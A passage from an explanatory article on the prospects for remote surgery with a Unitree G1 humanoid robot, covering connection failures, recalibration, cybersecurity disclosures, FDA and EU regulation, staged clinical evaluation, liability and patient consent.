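- If it is holding tissue out of the way, it should keep hold without pulling.
- If it is pinching a bleeding artery, opening the jaws or withdrawing could be the worst thing it could do.

A rule such as "withdraw after ten seconds" would therefore be unsafe without someone at the bedside to approve it.

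The robot must also wait for the surgeon when the connection returns. The surgeon's hands may have moved several centimetres by then, and the robot would jump if it followed them immediately. The system could disconnect the hand controllers automatically and leave them disconnected until the surgeon has checked a fresh picture and pressed the console's foot pedal.

A second line makes such interruptions rarer. If two lines are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But if they share a cable or a power supply in the clinic, one fault can disable both. A loose cable beside the patient interrupted the prostate operation in São Paulo. A village might combine fibre with a satellite link. The delay would then change suddenly when the system switched between them, so the robot should pause and tell the surgeon before it continues.

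If both lines fail, someone on site has to take over. A spare console like the one in the Chinese trial would help if the connection failed, but not if the robot did. The humanoid is light, so people can move it away from the table more easily than an 820-kilogram machine. The San Diego team also showed that a person could work through the ports with one robot arm moved aside. The team had time to prepare, however, and a remote team would need quick-release mounts and practice removing the robot in an emergency.

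### Recalibrating from far away

In San Diego, a recalibration was only a nuisance, because surgeons and engineers who had built or practised with the system were there to do it.

In a village clinic, a nurse or doctor would have to keep the markers visible and move the robot without contaminating anything, while the patient lay under anaesthesia with an abdomen full of gas. An engineer in another city could look through the head camera, restart software and check the numbers, but could not push the robot 5 centimetres to the left. If the nurse or doctor could not get the robot to work, the local team would have to finish the operation without it.

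On a spacecraft, the crew would have even less help. The team positioned or recalibrated the robot eight times in the first pig operation. If a crew had to ask Earth one question each time, waiting for answers would add a total of about 20 seconds on the Moon, 48 minutes on Mars when it is closest to Earth, and six hours when it is farthest. The crew would have to be able to recalibrate the robot without help from Earth, even if a crew member was operating it.

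Ideally, the robot would notice the drift, stop, find the ports again and test its instruments by itself before asking the surgeon to continue. A motorised stand could also move it back within reach. The team could easily test the robot's progress by sending the engineers to another room and counting how often they had to come back.

### Security

A telesurgery robot must accept commands from outside the hospital, and an attacker might use the same connection. Security researchers have studied the G1 closely because it is affordable and widely available.

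*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that a G1 connected to servers in China within seconds of starting up, then sent data about its condition every 300 seconds without the user's knowledge or consent. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), researchers found that the robot repeatedly captured audio and sent it to distant servers. Audio from an operating room could include a patient's name and diagnosis.

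Choosing another maker would not necessarily solve the problem, because the G1 may still be better protected than many other robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found the same traffic and serious weaknesses, but called its security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics.

In September 2025, researchers disclosed a security flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree models, including the G1. Someone nearby could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the researchers contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped answering in July. After the researchers went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

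Unitree responded much better the next time. In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over a G1 from within Bluetooth range. By then the company had fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service, and it paid Laflamme a reward. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that Laflamme described the cooperation as close to ideal. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that new software from 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this.

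IEEE Spectrum relays advice to keep Unitree robots on an isolated network with Bluetooth switched off. A laboratory can do this, but telesurgery requires a connection from outside. A separate, well-protected computer could receive the surgeon's commands and forward only those that the robot should carry out. The San Diego console sends its commands through ROS 2, which does not encrypt them or check who sent them unless engineers turn those functions on.

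*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes the protections of a better-secured robot, which are a reasonable minimum for a medical one:

- It encrypts its communications.
- The robot and the computer that controls it both prove their identity.
- It has a way to detect software that someone has tampered with.
- Each robot has its own keys, so a break-in at one does not unlock the others.

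A surgical robot would also need a stop button that works without the network and a lock that prevents software updates during an operation. Encryption cannot stop an attacker from blocking the connection, so security also requires the robot to respond safely when the connection is lost.

Engineers need to fix security flaws in a surgical robot's software quickly, but they also need to test every change carefully, because it might affect how the arm moves. Keeping the network software separate from the software that controls the arms would let them update one without retesting everything.

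American policy may limit the choice of robot. On 28 July 2026, less than three weeks after the pig study appeared, the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made humanoids to its list of equipment that threatens national security. Paganini (2026) explains in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* that new models generally can't get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. Already authorised models can stay on sale and receive security updates until 2029. The San Diego team can therefore keep using its G1, but may have to choose its larger humanoid from American or already authorised models. A hospital would also hesitate to buy a surgical robot whose security updates might stop in three years.

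### Nine months to an operation

Liu predicted fast progress to Cockerill because the project had gone from idea to live surgery in nine months. That is plausible for some of the faults, since humanoid makers want longer arms, stronger motors and shorter delays for factory work anyway, and the surgeons can benefit without paying for the development. Yip told Oitzman that autonomous procedures designed for a da Vinci might one day transfer to a humanoid almost by copy and paste.

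A surgical robot must rarely fail, and must do no harm when it does. Reaching that reliability takes longer than building a prototype that succeeds once, because engineers have to find faults that seldom appear. To be 95% confident that fewer than one operation in 100 fails, the team would need about 300 operations in a row without a failure.

Design changes also make earlier tests less relevant. Longer arms affect the robot's balance, drapes affect its cooling, and brakes affect how it responds to a fault. Humanoid makers may release a better model every year, but a medical developer has to settle on one and keep testing it. Yip called a humanoid "a potentially good platform for many things, but an expert at nothing", and does not expect one to match a da Vinci's accuracy even after that testing.

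Giving robots simpler jobs first could help engineers find rare faults. Humanoid.guide's *Framework puts humanoid operating room robots in support roles* describes a proposal by Kernbach, Brat, Topol and colleagues to start with laboratory tests and low-risk work such as stocking supplies and preparing operating rooms. Engineers could learn how often a robot overheats or loses its balance in a storeroom, where a fault would not endanger a patient.

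## What proof and permission would be needed to treat people?

To learn how patients fare when the humanoid operates on them, the San Diego team would have to test it in stages, beginning with more animals. Work in a storeroom can expose a robot's faults but can't provide this evidence. The team would also need permission from regulators, hospitals and the patients.

### From two pigs to routine care

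Operations are harder to test than drugs. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* gives three reasons: the result depends on the surgeon's skill, surgeons and engineers keep changing the technique as they learn, and surgeons' and patients' preferences often make it difficult to assign treatments at random. Researchers published the IDEAL framework (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study) in 2009 to deal with these problems. A later version added a stage 0 for work before the first patient.

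The last column of this table applies the stages to the humanoid.

| Stage | Purpose | Patients | For a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safety and feasibility | None | Animals that survive the operation, then cadavers |
| 1, idea | Proof of concept | Fewer than ten, highly selected | First patients, with a surgeon at the bedside |
| 2a, development | Refining the technique | Few, selected | Every patient in a row, while engineers still adjust the robot |
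| 2b, exploration | Learning, and planning a trial | Many | Several hospitals using a settled design |
| 3, assessment | Comparison | Many | Randomised trial |
| 4, long-term study | Surveillance | All who are eligible | A registry of patients |

The humanoid is at IDEAL stage 0. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, starts stage 1 with the first patient. *A registry-based modified IDEAL stage 2b evaluation of urological procedures* counts laboratory and cadaver studies as stage 1, which would put the humanoid at that stage.

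The next pigs should be allowed to recover from surgery, because a small bile leak or a burn to the main bile duct may cause no trouble until days later. Veterinarians would need to watch the animals for several weeks and then examine their abdomens. During some of these operations, engineers could also deliberately cut the robot's power or connection, which they could never do with a human patient.

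Tests on cadavers would show whether the robot's short arms can reach everything in a human abdomen, including a large one. But cadavers don't breathe or bleed, and pigs rarely have the scarred, inflamed gallbladders that make the operation difficult in people. The team needs tests on both, but only operations on patients can show how well the robot works on a diseased gallbladder in a living person.

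The first patients should be thin, otherwise healthy and not in urgent need of surgery, like the woman in Strasbourg in 2001. The console should be in the same room, with a second surgeon at the table ready to take over. Hospitals can also keep early patients longer after surgery. Aksakal and colleagues describe a Chinese hospital that kept its first remote-surgery patient for 11 days, although he had no complications, because its rules for new techniques required extra monitoring.

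Purpose-built robots have already followed this path for the same operation. *IDEAL–compliant implementation of the Dexter® surgical robot in cholecystectomy* describes stages 2a and 2b for the Dexter, a smaller competitor of the da Vinci. Staff trained on models and cadavers, did pilot operations, and then systematically recorded complications and operating times while refining their methods.

Few surgical robots complete every stage of IDEAL. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found in 2023 that only Intuitive's had done so, after more than 20 years on the market. Most others had got no further than stage 2b, though hospitals were already buying some of them. IDEAL is voluntary, and its chair, Peter McCulloch, suggested that competition between companies can push hospitals to adopt robots before anyone has fully evaluated them.

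### How many operations are enough?

If a robot causes a serious injury in a proportion *p* of operations, the probability of completing *n* operations without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no serious injury occurs in those *n* operations, the highest plausible injury rate, with 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this probability 5%. When *n* is about 30 or more, that rate is very close to 3 ÷ *n*.

| Operations without a serious injury | Rate that could still be true |
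|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Neither pig operation had serious complications during surgery, but two operations are too few to rule out the robot causing them in three-quarters of operations. Nobody expects it to be that dangerous, though that judgment is based on watching the surgeons work rather than on the number of complications.

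Ruling out an injury rate above 1% takes 300 operations without an injury, or about 470 if one occurs. Even 1% would be poor for gallbladder removal, since it is about three times the rate at which surgeons injure the main bile duct in keyhole operations (roughly 3 in 1,000).

A randomised trial can't settle this either. If 95% of operations go to plan and researchers accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points, they need about 300 patients in each group. To have a good chance of detecting that the humanoid had doubled bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.6%, they would need about 7,800 in each group. Only a registry that follows patients after the robot is on sale could realistically include that many.

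Regulators authorise surgical robots before anyone knows how often they cause rare injuries. The trial used to authorise MIRA, a small robot, included 30 operations. Even if none had caused a serious injury, the true rate could still have been one in 11 operations. Regulators also rely on bench tests, animal studies and comparisons with similar devices, but few devices resemble a humanoid.

### Permission in the United States

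Before a surgeon in an American hospital could try the humanoid on a patient, even a willing and well-informed one, the team would need an investigational device exemption. This is permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test an unauthorised device on people. The application includes the laboratory and animal results, a risk analysis and the consent form. An ethics board must also approve the study. The FDA has a version of the exemption for early feasibility studies, which usually start with about ten patients, and this matches stage 1.

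An exemption does not allow anyone to sell the robot. For that, a company has three main routes:

- **Clearance**, also called 510(k), requires evidence that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.
- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk.
- **Premarket approval** is the strictest route, for devices with the highest risk, and usually requires substantial clinical trials.

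Most surgical robots have reached the market through FDA clearance. *Robotic Surgery Devices*, a guide for manufacturers, puts them in the FDA's middle risk class, under the regulation for endoscopes. If a new device uses different technology, a company can claim it is equivalent to an existing device only if the difference raises no new kind of safety question. A free-standing humanoid does raise one because it could fall onto the patient, so it would probably need De Novo classification, as MIRA did, or premarket approval. Bolting the robot to a stand might make clearance possible.

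The instruments' clearance does not help much, because it covers only use by hand. The mount, motor and computer that replaced the surgeon's hand can each fail in ways that a hand doesn't. The FDA would have to assess the whole system, including the head camera, port markers, console and software, and it would also have to assess the connection if the system were used remotely. The company applying would also need control over Unitree's software updates. Liang and colleagues have published their code, so other laboratories can check and repeat the work, but a company would still have to test and document the code as medical software.

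Doctors may use an authorised device for purposes its maker never listed, since the FDA generally does not regulate how they treat patients. They could not use the G1 on this basis, because it is not an authorised medical device for any purpose.

The existing authorisations are narrower than many patients probably realise. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* explains that the agency cleared surgical robots for use by trained physicians in an operating room, so a company that wanted to sell one for a ship's sickbay might have to show that it works safely there. The agency relied on 30 days of follow-up for operations that surgeons often do on people with cancer, such as prostate removal, and it has not authorised any robot specifically to treat cancer. Most of the patients who have had remote surgery since 2020 had cancer, and good short-term results don't show whether their treatment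 worked in the long term.

In September 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on what companies should submit for surgical robots. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), from an insurer of device makers, says it appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on them. The draft covers local teleoperation, with the console in the same operating room as the patient. It excludes autonomous robots and remote teleoperation, which the FDA defines as having the console anywhere outside that room, although some of its advice may apply to both.

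The San Diego setup was local under this definition. If the team moved the console across the corridor, the draft would no longer cover the setup. A remote humanoid would also have to keep following the ports by itself whenever the connection failed, and the FDA might consider that a degree of autonomy.

The FDA has only begun to work out what it wants from such machines. It scheduled a workshop on remote and autonomous devices for 2 and 3 December 2026, with basic terminology on the agenda. The notice, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), invites patients and manufacturers to help the agency understand the benefits and risks. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* that the agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. The agency therefore has long experience of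 robots used with a surgeon nearby, but very little of robots used without one nearby.

Surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Final guidance on locally operated robots could therefore come fairly soon, though guidance on remote surgery will probably take longer.

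### Which approvals cover telesurgery?

A robot can be on sale in a country without having permission for remote use there. By late 2026 the position was roughly this:

| Place | Status | Does it cover telesurgery? |
|---|---|---|
| China | The regulator approved a remote version of the Toumai in 2025 | Yes, for that system |
| India | The regulator approved the SSi Mantra, an Indian robot, for telesurgery in December 2024 | Yes, for that system |
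| European Union | The Chinese robot used for the patient in Gibraltar has the CE mark | Unclear |
| United States | The FDA allowed the Florida study | Only within the study |

A CE mark applies to the purpose the maker states, and for a surgical robot an independent body checks the evidence for that purpose. Digi.no calls the robot the first of its kind on the EU market. Ordinary surgical robots have had CE marks for years, so "first of its kind" may well refer to remote surgery, but a hospital should check the stated purpose before relying on the mark. The Gibraltar operation does not show that the mark covers remote surgery, because it was part of a study and neither London nor Gibraltar is in the EU.

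Medical technology companies are already preparing for telesurgery to become an option for more patients, according to Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*

None of these approvals would transfer to a humanoid. An approval for the Toumai covers its own arms, console and software, so a company with a humanoid would have to seek new approval in each market.

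### Safety standards for a robot on legs

Regulators rely on technical standards so that they don't have to invent a test for every hazard. Robotic surgical equipment has its own standard, IEC 80601-2-77, which adds to the general standard for electrical medical equipment, IEC 60601-1. Other standards cover risk management, software and cybersecurity.

The general standard requires that equipment in normal use not topple on a surface tilted by 5 degrees. A standing G1 could pass this stability test only with its power on.

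An ordinary emergency stop on a factory arm cuts the power, and brakes hold the arm where it is. A humanoid robot must actively keep itself upright, so the same stop would make it fall. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been drafting a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, but it is meant for industry, where factories can keep people out of the area where a robot might fall. A surgical patient has to stay within reach of the instruments.

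A company could fix its robot to a heavy stand during surgery and test the two together like any other surgical machine. That would be far easier than trying to combine the two sets of rules and prove that the robot balances reliably enough to operate on people.

### Licences across borders

In the United States, a doctor generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is. The Florida operation took place within one state and one hospital group, so licensing across states was not an issue. For telemedicine, EU law instead treats care as taking place in the country where the provider is established. Lawmakers wrote that rule mainly with consultations in mind, and it is unclear how it applies when a surgeon in one country moves the instruments and a team in another places the ports, gives the anaesthetic and deals with bleeding.

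The hospital must also accept the distant surgeon as a member of its staff, and should check that surgeon's experience with the robot. The FDA doesn't check this experience, and leaves training to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals. A small hospital with no robotic surgeons of its own would therefore have to judge the distant surgeon's qualifications without being able to assess their work.

Aksakal and colleagues say that consent, privacy, liability and jurisdiction remain poorly defined and hold back telesurgery. Regulators are still discussing them. The agenda for the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Session* (2026) includes safety and liability in cross-border telesurgery, and separates telesurgery from remote proctoring, in which the distant expert only supervises.

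### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Imagine that a cable comes loose, as it did in São Paulo, while a remote surgeon is clipping an artery. The artery tears and the patient loses a lot of blood before the local surgeon can stop it. At least five parties might share the blame:

- the hospital, if its staff did not secure the cable
- the robot's maker, if the instrument moved after the signal stopped
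- the network operator, if the backup line failed as well
- the distant surgeon, if the connection had already been unreliable and the surgeon carried on
- the local surgeon, if taking over took longer than it should have

To sort this out, investigators would need recordings of the surgeon's commands, the robot's movements, the network and the video, all timed by synchronised clocks. A half-second difference between two clocks could make it look as if the surgeon had moved before the connection failed.

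The parties can divide responsibility by contract in advance, as the Canadian hospitals, surgeons and companies did in 2003. The network operator is likely to be the most reluctant to accept it. Telecommunications contracts commonly limit compensation to part of the fee. A promise that a line will work 99.99% of the time also still allows about 53 minutes of failure a year, which could harm a patient if they fell during an operation.

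There is also some doubt about who counts as a humanoid's maker. Unitree builds the robot, but a company that adds surgical mounts and software would take on most of the responsibility. New EU liability rules, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, count software as a product and treat a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

### What patients should be told

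*A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery* compares what earlier articles and guidelines ask surgeons to explain. For a remote operation with a humanoid, a patient would need answers to at least these questions:

- How many people has this robot operated on, and what happened to them?
- Where will the surgeon be, and how often has that surgeon operated remotely?
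- Who will be in the room, and can that person finish the operation alone?
- What will happen if the robot or the connection fails?
- Could I have an ordinary operation here, or travel for one?
- Who will look after me if a complication appears next week?
- Who will see and keep the recordings?

The fifth question is the hardest for a humanoid trial. The first patients would almost certainly be in a well-equipped hospital, where they could have the same operation with a da Vinci robot or ordinary keyhole instruments. They would take an extra risk with no likely benefit to themselves. Surgeons may ethically invite people to take that risk only if they explain this plainly and do not describe the humanoid as a more advanced treatment.

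Patients should also know about the surgeons' and engineers' financial interests. Liang and colleagues declare that Ryan Broderick is a consultant to three device companies, one of which makes the Dexter, and that Michael Yip co-founded Channel Robotics and runs a consulting business. Because of these ties, someone else should judge whether the first human operations succeeded, though such ties are common in this field and don't make the results wrong.

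A wounded soldier or someone pulled from a collapsed building often cannot think these questions over. American rules allow some emergency research without consent under strict conditions, including consulting the community beforehand and having evidence that the treatment might help. A team could meet the last condition only after trials in people who had time to decide, so the battlefield and search-and-rescue uses that the San Diego team describes would have to come later.

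### Nearby first, then far away

Showing that a humanoid operates safely with the surgeon in the room would not prove that it is safe with the surgeon in another city. A remote trial would also need local operations for comparison. Suppose ten in 100 remote operations with a humanoid failed. If eight in 100 also failed with the surgeon nearby, engineers should work on the robot. If only one in 100 did, they should look at the connection and how the two teams work together.

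Local tests should therefore come first, and surgical societies and researchers have generally followed that order with purpose-built robots. The Chinese group that compared remote with local surgery could draw on an earlier randomised trial of its robot with the surgeon on site. Japan's 2019 legal framework allows remote surgical support only if a surgeon who is with the patient supervises it. The Japan Surgical Society's first guidelines, in 2022, set out who is responsible for what and who pays. The new edition, *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (2026), focuses on remote support and mentoring, in which a local surgeon stays involved throughout. It adds requirements for staff, hospitals, networks and cybersecurity, calls for a registry, and includes model consent forms and contracts.

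In its white paper, SAGES supports a similarly gradual approach to robots that use AI, with the AI tested separately, then on simulators, and only then in patients. A humanoid team that wanted to add automatic camera control or clipping could follow the same advice and add one function at a time.

An international group of 51 people has also published *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026). The group includes Mehran Anvari, who ran the Canadian service, and Stephen Bartlett, who led the cadaver study between Chicago and Bethesda. Its members know more about telesurgery than almost anyone, but many have spent years promoting it, and at least one is from a telesurgery company, Sovato Health. Their recommendations will be more convincing if surgeons without such ties reach the same conclusions.

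Surgical teams can increase the distance between surgeon and patient in steps. Aksakal and colleagues describe two prostate operations in Luanda with the surgeon about 1 kilometre from the patient and a network delay of 6 to 8 milliseconds. At that range the delay is negligible, but the two teams have to communicate through microphones and cope with any lost connection. The surgeon can still reach the patient within minutes. The humanoid's first remote patient should be no farther from the surgeon than that.

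Testing in this order would take longer, and people in places without a specialist might reasonably object that they would be the ones waiting. To shorten the wait, engineers could test the connection on models and animals while surgeons treat the first local patients. A single trial could later compare three groups: the humanoid with the surgeon nearby, the humanoid with the surgeon far away, and ordinary keyhole surgery. The comparison with keyhole surgery would matter most to a hospital that has no robot.
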